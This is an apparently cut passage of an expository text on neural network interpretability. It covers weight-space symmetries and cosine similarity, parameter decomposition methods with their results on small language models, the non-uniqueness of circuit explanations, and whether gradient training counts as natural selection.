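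A claim about weights may concern the network's outputs, the steps of its computation, or its response to a specific treatment, and it should hold under every change of weights that preserves whichever of these it concerns. Gradient descent and random noise of equal size on every weight treat all directions in weight space alike. Rotating a head's queries and keys together therefore doesn't affect how the network responds to these treatments, but scaling the queries up and the keys down by the same factor does. Adam, pruning by size, and rounding to a fixed grid act on each weight separately, so rotation also affects the network's response to them. Renumbering neurons doesn't affect the response to any of these treatments.

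Research on flatness went wrong by mixing these kinds of claim. Many researchers had proposed that networks do better on new data when the loss rises slowly around their weights. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that rescaling turns a ReLU network into an equivalent one with arbitrarily high curvature. Both networks give the same outputs and so do equally well on new data, which means curvature alone can't explain how well either does.

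*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) corrects for this by multiplying the flatness measure by the squared size of the weights. In the two-weight network, the curvature with respect to a is b², so the corrected measure is a²b², which is 1 at every solution. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) argues that such corrections work only when one factor scales a whole layer. Suppose f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, with all four weights equal to 1. The curvature with respect to the first layer is b₁² + b₂² = 2 and the layer's squared size is also 2, so the corrected measure is 4. Changing a₁ to 10 and b₁ to 0.1 leaves the function the same but raises the corrected measure to about 102.

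### ReLU neurons

Rescaling can give a ReLU neuron's incoming weights any size without changing the network's function, so ranking neurons by that size reveals nothing about the function. The product of the incoming and outgoing weights is more useful because rescaling doesn't change it. The neuron described earlier has incoming weight 3, bias −1 and outgoing weight 4. Multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by the outgoing weight gives 12 and −4. The rescaled copy, with 6, −2 and 2, gives the same products. In a deeper network, the equivalent is the product of all the weights along a path from input to output, in which the scaling factor of every neuron on the path cancels.

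A ReLU neuron's function depends on the sign of its incoming weight as well as on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) both have a product of 1, but the first is nonzero only for positive x and the second only for negative x. Positive rescaling preserves the sign of the incoming weight. With tanh neurons, flipping the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so calling a single connection excitatory or inhibitory means nothing unless one also gives the sign of the neuron's outgoing weight.

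Some equivalent changes alter even the products. For example, if two neurons switch on at the same point and in the same direction, increasing one's slope and decreasing the other's by the same amount changes both products but not the network's output.

In practice, weight size may still be a fair guide to importance. Weight decay tends to balance incoming and outgoing sizes, and when they are balanced, a larger incoming size means a larger product of the two. This balance depends on how the network was trained, so anyone who relies on it should check for it first.

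### Attention heads and the residual stream

A head's query and key matrices can change together without affecting any output, so a single entry of either matrix has no meaning by itself. Elhage and colleagues instead base their readings on the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which do have meaning by themselves.

These products still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. For small models with one layer of attention and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues removed that dependence too. If W_E holds the initial token vectors and W_U is the final matrix, then

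W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

has a score for every pair of tokens, and

W_U W_O W_V W_E

has the effect of each attended token on the score of each possible next token. Rotating the stream leaves both tables unchanged because each rotation meets its inverse inside the product.

They judged from the second table that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copy tokens. The tables also explain a type of error. If one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because one table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the other links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither involves all three words at once. Every equivalent choice of query, key, value and output matrices produces the same error.

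Even these tables contain some arbitrary numbers. Adding the same amount to all the scores that one token gives doesn't change the softmax fractions, so scores from different tokens aren't comparable. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalise them. A zero in one head's table may mean only that another head does the same job. Elhage and colleagues also set aside layer normalisation, which multiplies each vector by a factor that depends on the input. With rotary encoding, W_QᵀW_K gives only the score between a token and itself, and every other distance needs its own product, with the rotation for that distance between W_Qᵀ and W_K.

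The same approach can link distant layers. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix with which one layer writes to the stream by the matrix with which a later layer reads from it. They call the result virtual weights, which don't depend on the stream's coordinates. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses a similar product in a model with 8 billion weights. It splits weight matrices into components that each read along one direction and write along another. It scores how strongly two components interact partly by the dot product of the first one's write direction with the second one's read direction. Comparing these scores requires a convention about length, because doubling the length of a component's read direction and halving that of its write direction leaves the component unchanged but doubles its score with every earlier component.

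The large coordinates that Adam produces in the residual stream are evidence of how the network was trained, not of what it computes. They still matter to an engineer who wants to round the stream's values.

### Cosine similarity

In models like word2vec, stretching the learned vectors can change the cosines between them without changing any prediction. For example, if two words have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0 and they appear unrelated. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 8 and both have length √10, so their cosine is now 0.8. The predictions stay the same if the first coordinate of every context vector is divided by 3. A context vector of (2, 1) becomes (2/3, 1), and its dot products with the two words are still 3 and 1.

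Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out when this freedom exists in recommender systems. Their model starts from a table X that records which users chose which items, and approximates it by XABᵀ. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. They compared two training objectives, where ‖ ‖² means the sum of squared entries and λ sets the strength of a penalty:

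1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Objective 1 depends only on the product ABᵀ, so each dimension of the item vectors can be rescaled without changing the objective, as long as the same dimension of the user vectors is scaled by the inverse factor. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of scaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly 0. Another choice gives quite different cosines but the same predictions.

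Objective 2 removes this freedom by penalising the two sets of vectors separately, much as weight decay would. Suppose the squares of one coordinate add up to p over all users and q over all items. Multiplying that coordinate by d for the items and dividing it by d for the users changes its penalty from p + q to p/d² + qd², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Only rotations remain free, and they don't affect cosines. But Steck and colleagues note that objective 1 predicted held-out data better in earlier experiments, so switching to objective 2 may make predictions worse. They also leave open whether its unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

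Their evidence comes from linear models. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, the cosines between items differed greatly from one permitted rescaling to another. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but didn't test any. A real training run does settle on one rescaling, so its cosines aren't strictly arbitrary. For instance, gradient descent from small starting weights tends to leave the two matrices balanced. But the cosines then depend partly on the training procedure.

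Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training on dot products and then measuring cosines. He argues that if training keeps every item vector at length 1, any stretch would break that constraint, so there is no freedom to stretch the vectors. Normalising them only after training does not remove that freedom.

His proof overlooks that a gain in one coordinate can cancel a loss in another. If the two vectors above are scaled to length 1, multiplying their first coordinates by √1.8 and their second by √0.2 leaves both lengths at 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. With k coordinates, no stretch can preserve every length if the collection includes k vectors whose squared coordinates are linearly independent. His conclusion therefore holds for almost any realistic collection of items. It also agrees with one of Steck and colleagues' suggestions,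 to train on cosine similarity directly. However, a unique cosine can still be a poor measure of meaning.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested how much cosines can change in small trained networks. He multiplied a hidden layer's vectors by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the classifier that follows. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between pairs of inputs changed by 0.13 on average for handwritten digits and by 0.05 for CIFAR-10 images. In both, an input kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. If the hidden layer ends in ReLUs, most such matrices can't be absorbed into the earlier weights, so the altered network has an extra linear layer. Rescaling individual neurons can also change cosines, and it needs no extra layer.

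Cosines can also mislead when the vectors have not been transformed. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements.

### Invariants and standard representatives

One way to deal with these freedoms is to use only invariants, quantities that have the same value for every equivalent setting. The other is to choose a standard representative of each equivalence class and describe that one.

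Invariants can be very large. For a head of size 64 in a stream 2,048 wide, the query and key matrices together have about 262,000 entries, while their product has 4.2 million. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of Elhage and colleagues' tables has 2.5 billion. Invariants also describe pairs or paths, so they may not be enough to answer a question about one neuron. And we only know that a quantity is invariant under the symmetries someone has checked, which may not be all the symmetries a transformer has.

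Using invariants still leaves some choices to make. Steck and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions instead of its vectors, which for words means comparing rows of the table of word–context products. The cosine between two rows doesn't depend on how one stretches the arbitrary coordinates, but it does depend on which contexts the table includes. With the contexts (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rows for the two example words are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. If the table instead contains nine contexts like (1, 0) for every one like (0, 1), the cosine is 0.8.

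Choosing one standard version from each set of equivalent networks keeps the network at its original size. For ReLU neurons, one could require the incoming weights and bias to have a combined length of 1, which turns 3, −1 and 4 into about 0.95, −0.32 and 12.6. For hidden vectors, Cain suggests whitening, a linear map that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a mean square of 1. This turns (3, 1) and (3, −1) back into (1, 1) and (1, −1), undoing the stretch.

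However, the convention affects the result. Whitening any two vectors that don't lie on one line gives them a cosine of 0, whatever they represent. The same happens with k linearly independent vectors with k entries each, which explains the case in which every item resembled only itself. With many more vectors than dimensions, whitening gives more informative cosines, but they depend on the dataset used to compute the whitening transform.

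Whitening also leaves the choice of rotation open, so individual coordinates still have no meaning. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) choose the axes by independent component analysis, which makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. They then interpret cosine similarity as a sum of similarities, one for each axis. Rotating the axes would change the parts but not the total, so any interpretation of the parts is only as well justified as the choice of axes.

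### The training recipe as a description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that trained weights are the right thing to describe. They argue from length rather than symmetry, because they hold that understanding a system requires a compact description of it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, but nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph-labelling task, below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed networks were unreadable.

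They explain this by saying that most of the information in a network comes from its data, and that many facts about the world follow from no principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. The architecture, the loss and the learning rule, however, are compact. They conclude that researchers best understand networks through these three components, at least "for the moment", and they recommend that neuroscientists likewise concentrate on how brains develop and learn.

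The recipe supports general claims, because whatever follows from it holds for every run, but it doesn't determine which solution a given run reached. McCoy and colleagues trained a hundred copies of BERT with one recipe, and the copies differed widely in how far they relied on shared words. Nobody could have predicted from the recipe which copies would do so. The recipe and the random seed together determine the solution in principle, but the only known way to find it is to run the training and examine the result.

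It is now common to build on existing weights when training a network for a new task. Each of those BERT copies, for example, began from weights that Google had trained for another purpose. The copies are a counterexample to another claim by Lillicrap and Kording, that the weights of a finished network are of little use beyond the exact task it already performs.

By Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition, people can understand a network without a short description of all of it. For example, whether a particular copy of BERT relies on shared words has a short answer, even if the whole network has no short description. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a case where researchers found such an answer in the weights. Gonçalves and Welchman had trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, which requires matching points in the two images that show the same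 point in the scene. They traced the strength and sign of its weights and found that it mainly used negative weights to suppress wrong matches, although they might have expected positive weights that detect right ones. If its neurons are ReLUs, the signs survive any rescaling, but comparisons of strength have to use products of weights. Lillicrap and Kording, who expect simple tasks to have compact solutions, could reply that judging depth is a simple task, but the training recipe alone would not have revealed this solution.

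## Splitting the weights into mechanisms, and whether the split is unique

Researchers explained the depth-judging network by tracing its individual weights. Language models are harder to divide into mechanisms. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and several attention heads may perform one function together, so researchers have to decide which weights belong to a mechanism before they can explain it. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods developed since 2025, is designed to divide the weights into mechanisms automatically.

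### Why a list of weights has no given parts

The architecture groups weights into matrices and neurons, but a mechanism learned in training can span several of them. Arithmetic doesn't determine a unique split either, because a matrix can be written as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways, just as 5 equals both 2 + 3 and 7 − 2.

To prefer one split over another, we need to know how the network uses its weights on different inputs. On any single input, almost all of weight space is degenerate, meaning that the weights can vary in most dimensions without changing the output. If a 768 × 768 matrix W multiplies a vector x, adding any matrix D with Dx = 0 to W leaves the result unchanged, and this condition rules out only 768 of the 589,824 dimensions in which W can vary. But a change that is harmless on one input usually matters on another. If part of the weights can vary freely on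 one group of inputs but not on a second group, the network probably uses that part only on the second group. Parameter decomposition uses these differences in degeneracy to find mechanisms.

For example, here are two ways to split the 2 × 2 identity matrix:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one part for each input, while the second needs both. If every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. If the inputs point in all directions, both splits nearly always need both parts, and there is no reason to prefer either.

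### How the method works

The current method comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It leaves the original network as it is and trains a description of its weights:

1. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a remainder. A subcomponent has the form uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors, so it has rank one. Given an input x, it computes the number v·x and outputs that multiple of u. It therefore reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u.
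2. A second neural network receives the original network's activations. For every subcomponent at every token, it outputs a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the original network needs that subcomponent there.
3. The computer rebuilds the weights with each subcomponent multiplied by a number m, called a mask, which can lie anywhere between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is, and one with g = 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. The remainder always has g = 0.
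4. The rebuilt network predicts the next token, and the loss is the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the original. Some of the masks are random. An adversary chooses others, using gradient ascent to make the predictions as bad as the permitted range allows.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the subcomponents and the second network to lower this loss and several penalties.

The result should meet four demands:

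- Faithfulness to the parameters: the parts add up to the original weights. The remainder guarantees this, and a penalty keeps the remainder small.
- Minimality: the network needs as few parts as possible on any one input. A penalty on g encourages this.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: removing the unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output.
- Simplicity: each part contains as little computational machinery as possible.

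Mechanistic faithfulness is the strictest of these. Without it, one could cheat by using a separate component for every training text and switching on only the matching one. Suppose the identity matrix above receives inputs in eight directions, spaced evenly over a half-circle. Eight subcomponents, one for each direction, would reproduce every output with only one active at a time. But switching the other seven back on makes the output four times too large. The permitted masks include this case, so the cheat has a high loss.

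A rank-one subcomponent isn't necessarily simple. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when v·x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They therefore added a penalty of roughly s·log₂(1 + s) for each subcomponent, where s is the number of times it is needed in a batch. A subcomponent needed 1,000 times adds about 9,970 to the penalty, while two needed 500 times each add about 8,970 together, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty.

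An adversary can also be too powerful. Suppose 1,000 unused mechanisms each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones can raise it to about 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same settings for every text in a batch, so it can exploit only flaws that affect many texts.

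The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. Each of its components took as much memory as the whole network. Users also had to guess how many components each input needed, and the method estimated the components' importance from gradients, which can be misleading. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead used rank-one subcomponents, learned importance values and random masks, and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. Random masks were too weak a test for language models because they rarely produced the worst combinations of mask values. The 2026 version added the adversary and the penalty on frequent use.

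### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on part of the Pile. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, which hold more than half of the weights. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents for the other 24 matrices. About 10,000 of these were used, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

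The table shows the rebuilt model's loss. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

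The 205 subcomponents thus reproduce most of the model's behaviour but lose the improvements from the last seven-eighths of its training. The adversary does more damage, raising the KL divergence to 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks and to 25 after 160 steps, when the predictions are unrelated to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this decomposition less robust than it should be, although they don't want complete robustness because of the noise problem above.

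They compared it with transcoders, wide networks trained to imitate an MLP layer while using only a few neurons at a time. With each method's usual training, the parameter decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This lead disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final predictions. The best of them then raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for a comparable decomposition. But those transcoders had learned to work with the original model's activations. When each one received activations altered by earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by about 3, while the decomposition's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every set-up. A subcomponent has to be part of the original matrix, but a transcoder can learn any computation that gives the right result under its training conditions.

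With fixed penalties, the number of subcomponents the decomposition uses also seems to depend on the network and not on how many are allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the allowance from half to four times the original, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the units they were given, often by dividing one unit's function among several.

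### How the model predicts a pronoun

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues again used an adversary to search for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, and found 150. They then estimated how strongly each one influences the others.

Two pathways contribute most to the prediction "her". One starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the first MLP respond to female names and texts about women, among other things. Attention in the last layer then copies this information to the position of "lost". Removing the final subcomponent of this pathway from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts at "lost", where the third layer's MLP responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

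A search without the adversary found only six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to these two pathways. With those six alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, higher than in the original model. But the six are only part of the mechanism, because they can produce "her" without suppressing the parts of the model that favour other words. When the adversary can choose how much of the other subcomponents to restore, the probability falls below 0.0005. With the 150-part circuit, the adversary can reduce it only to 0.443.

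For "The prince lost", a search without the adversary also found six subcomponents. When run on the princess sentence, these six predict "his", which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns and needs evidence of a woman to choose "her".

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained a small correction to the same matrix by gradient descent. With ten examples, the trained correction disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They chose this task because the model had subcomponents specifically for emoticons,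 so other edits may be harder. Still, the hand edit used no training examples and worked roughly as expected from their reading of the subcomponent.

### Decomposing part of a model

Decomposing a whole network takes a lot of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the parts that handle chosen inputs. Each matrix has a catch-all component that is always on for ordinary text, but the adversary can remove it for the chosen inputs, so the subcomponents must perform all of the matrix's computation on those inputs.

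Targeting CSS, the language that describes how web pages look, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition of the same model and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents predicted CSS much as the original did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but its predictions failed for every other language tested.

In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". They chose two pairs of subcomponents, with one subcomponent in each pair specific to numpy and the other to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its other predictions hardly changed. Training the decomposition had only tested the effects of weakening or removing subcomponents,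 so the successful swap is stronger evidence that these subcomponents store the associations.

### Using activations to choose a decomposition

A weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and Cao and colleagues add a requirement to narrow the choice. In their method, a single sparse code has to describe the activations in the residual stream and also determine which subcomponents are on, which ties each subcomponent to a feature of the activations. The active subcomponents have to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than the model's final output, which makes training easier in deep networks.

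They tested their method and that of Bushnaq and colleagues on one matrix in each of three models. A language model was given four texts on which one subcomponent was active and a fifth on which a different subcomponent was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Activation-grounded method | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
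| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

On the two larger models, the older method scored at or barely above chance. In Bushnaq and colleagues' odd-one-out test on the four-layer model, the older method's subcomponents had scored about as well as ordinary transcoder units when importances below 0.1 counted as inactive. Cao and colleagues tried a similar cutoff on the larger models, but the scores stayed near chance. These are a competitor's results, and the older method needs careful tuning for each model, but they suggest that it doesn't yet work well beyond small models.

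Cao and colleagues' method also found subcomponents in GPT-2 small that match steps of a circuit for choosing between two names in a sentence. Other researchers had already traced this circuit by different means. Deleting one pair of these subcomponents greatly weakened the attention pattern expected from the step that the pair matched.

However, their method drops one of the four requirements. It doesn't train subcomponents so that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination, because adding this requirement had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. The two methods therefore define a good split differently and may produce different splits of the same matrix. Using the activations adds a criterion that narrows the choice, but doesn't show that only one split is possible.

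### Agreement between runs

If a network had one correct set of parts, repeated runs of a good method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their model with five seeds and paired each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine between pairs was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. The last figure is lower because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their read and write directions. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01 by this measure, so the parts found in different runs are far more similar than chance would produce, but they are not the same. Transcoders with their usual training were more consistent across runs, scoring 0.81 and 0.61 for the two types tested.

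Vigouroux and Sharkey give several reasons why runs might differ, some of them harmless. For example, a mechanism of rank two or more can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways, as can the identity matrix when its inputs point in all directions. Only the sum of the pieces is then meaningful. But this may not explain most of the disagreement. When Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents into larger components, the average cosine rose only to 0.32, although they hadn't tuned the grouping carefully.

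Another reason is that a decomposition can rotate the queries and keys together, slightly away from the original weights, and still produce the right attention scores. The adversary should prevent this, because it can combine reconstructed queries with original keys. But Vigouroux and Sharkey found that the write directions in query and key matrices agreed less between runs than other directions did, which suggests that some drift remains.

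Two targeted runs on the numpy and pandas lines in the four-layer model agreed closely, especially in their read directions. But each run described only a small part of the model. One found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs. If two subcomponents are always active together on the target lines, with constant strength, a single one can replace both. The choice of inputs therefore affects which parts a researcher finds, even when the weights and method are the same and repeated runs agree.

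### Three kinds of plurality

Many weight settings can compute the same function, one weight setting can have many decompositions, and many algorithms can fit the same circuit. These ambiguities call for different responses.

The first is the least troublesome here, because a decomposition can be translated between equivalent settings of the weights. Suppose we multiply the query matrix of an attention head without rotary encoding by M, and its key matrix by M⁻ᵀ. Multiplying the write directions of the query subcomponents by M, and those of the key subcomponents by M⁻ᵀ, gives a decomposition of the new weights. Every masked version of the head has the same scores as before, so the importances carry over too. Statements about which tokens a subcomponent responds to therefore stay true, although the individual numbers in its write direction change.

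In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are unique in networks small enough that they could list every candidate. The networks computed Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that interpretability researchers use, and neither gave a unique answer. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and then interpret it. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit had several interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for activity in the network that matches its steps. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched different parts of it.

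A network with four ReLU neurons shows how this can happen. It receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether exactly one of them is 1:

- p = ReLU(a − b)
- q = ReLU(b − a)
- r = ReLU(a + b)
- s = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is ½(p + q + r) − s, and the answer is yes if this is above ¼. The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Each of the four neurons can be kept or deleted, which gives 16 possible circuits. Six of them produce the correct output for all four inputs. The two smallest of these six have no neurons in common. One uses p and q, which detect "a but not b" and "b but not a". The other uses r and s, which together count the inputs that are 1 and subtract when both are.

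Even after choosing p and q, the last step is open to interpretation. The circuit might output 1 if at least one neuron is on, or only if exactly one is on. No input distinguishes these rules, because p and q are never on together. Forcing both neurons to 1 gives an output of 1, which fits the first rule but not the second. It is debatable whether this counts against the second rule as a description of what the network does, because the network never enters that state by itself.

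The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition are a different case, because they belong to networks that compute different functions.

### Stricter tests

One reply to these results is that the tests were too weak. Requiring only the right answers leaves six circuits in the four-neuron network. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the answers to stay right when any of the deleted neurons are restored to any strength. The circuit of p and q fails this test because restoring r without s wrongly makes the output 1 when both inputs are 1. The circuit of r and s passes because the answers stay right with p and q at any strength between 0 and 1. The stricter test leaves one smallest circuit instead of two.

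The pronoun example follows the same pattern. The six-part circuit failed against the adversary, and so did a 14-part circuit found by a search with random masks, so neither is a full account.

Stricter tests can't always determine which split is right. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and either is sufficient, a split that includes only one copy passes, and minimality favours leaving the other out. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a toy transformer trained so that either of two attention layers could do the task alone. The decomposition missed many of the redundant subcomponents. A rough test found signs of the same problem in their CSS decomposition, but not in the 12-layer numpy and pandas one. Someone who deleted a mechanism to remove dangerous knowledge from a model could therefore leave a working copy behind.

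It is also unclear how strict the test should be. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general answer, but suggest requiring robustness to the removals someone might realistically want to make.

### Description length

Another reply is to prefer the shortest explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues use this idea to group subcomponents into larger components. If there are k groups, and group i contains rᵢ subcomponents and is needed sᵢ times, the description has length

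Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

The first term measures how much information it takes to name the group, and the second measures how much it takes to describe what is in it. The number α sets the balance between them.

Suppose k is 10,000 and two subcomponents are needed equally often. With α = 1, merging them shortens the description if one is needed at least 13% of the times the other is. With α = 10, the threshold is 60%. The number of mechanisms in the network therefore depends on α, which a researcher has to choose, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't explore this choice thoroughly.

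Description length also can't break an exact tie. The two smallest circuits in the four-neuron network each have two neurons, and if inputs to the identity matrix point equally in all directions, every split into two perpendicular rank-one parts has the same description length. The formula also measures the weights needed on each input, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they really want a short description of the computation, including the nonlinear steps, and nobody has a good general measure of that.

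### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider a third reply, that an explanation may only need to support prediction and control. Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. They think it quite possible that a network has a space of optimal decompositions that are all mechanistically faithful. In their view, faithfulness is probably closer to what matters than agreement between seeds.

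This is reasonable when the competing explanations agree on what the reader wants to know. All the splits of the identity matrix have the same sum, so deleting the whole mechanism has the same effect under every split. The effect of deleting one rank-one piece does depend on the split, but only because each split defines the pieces differently.

In the four-neuron network, both circuits reproduce the network's answers, but they have conflicting implications for which neurons can be deleted. The full network still answers every question correctly without p, but makes errors without s. The circuit of p and q implies the opposite. The circuit of r and s correctly implies that s is essential. It also implies that r is essential, which is wrong because p and q can compensate for the loss of r. Neither circuit is therefore enough for deciding which neurons to delete.

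## Whether gradient training is a form of natural selection

Gradient training and natural selection share some mathematics, but they differ in how changes arise and in which of many equivalent solutions they reach. People liken the two when they say that the loss "selects" useful weights or that a network "evolves". If training were a form of natural selection, interpretability researchers could reason about networks as biologists reason about organisms, dividing them into parts and often explaining a part by the selection that shaped it.

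### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes. In simpler words, they are:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so fitness is heritable.

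An ordinary training run fails the first condition because it has only one network. If we treat the network at successive steps as a series of individuals, the run still fails the second condition, because every network has exactly one successor, however high its loss, and so none reproduces more than another. The series does have something like heredity, since each step changes the weights only slightly and each network therefore resembles the one before.

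Training runs with different seeds differ, but they don't compete. An engineer who trains ten networks and keeps the best is selecting, but only once. Later runs inherit nothing unless they start from that network's weights.

Differences can come from any source under Lewontin's conditions. Biologists usually add that mutations are undirected, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to happen because it would be useful. A gradient step is directed, because backpropagation first computes which change would lower the loss. Random batches make the steps vary, but on average they still point along the gradient.

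### Cumulative selection without a population

Arthur argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. His main example, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a single combination lock, which does not reproduce. It has 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who tried one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to find a particular phrase. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even when the letters have to be found in order.

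Arthur calls this process cumulative selection. It requires that a system's features vary at random, that some of its states persist longer than others, and that each state persists about as long as the states just before it. Natural selection is a special case in which the system is a population.

He then applies the idea to stochastic gradient descent. The updates make the weights vary. A network far from the optimum has large gradients and changes quickly, while one near the optimum changes slowly and so persists. A small learning rate keeps successive states similar.

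Arthur considers the objection that the gradient directs this variation. He replies that allowing some bias does little harm, since selective breeding also controls how offspring vary and still meets Lewontin's conditions.

The comparison with breeding doesn't answer the objection. A breeder chooses which animals become parents but doesn't control which mutations their offspring carry. Gradient descent is more like editing the animals' genes according to a calculation, which few people would call selection.

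Gradient descent also works without any random variation. The two-weight network has a single training example, so nothing is random after the choice of starting weights, yet the run from (2, 0.1) still reaches a solution. Arthur says that a sieve sorting gravel doesn't perform cumulative selection because nothing in it varies at random, and by that criterion this run isn't cumulative selection either.

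Persistence isn't a reliable sign of a low loss either. A run that starts at (0, 0) stays there, although its loss is 0.5. Arthur says he includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas, and his framework suits methods that try random changes better than it suits gradient descent.

*Learning and selection* (Kingsbury, 2008) applies a slightly modified version of David Hull and colleagues' account of selection to learning in general, and concludes that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not. Calling gradient descent "learning" therefore doesn't show whether it is selection. That depends on how the method produces changes and which ones it keeps.

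### Why small random changes follow the gradient

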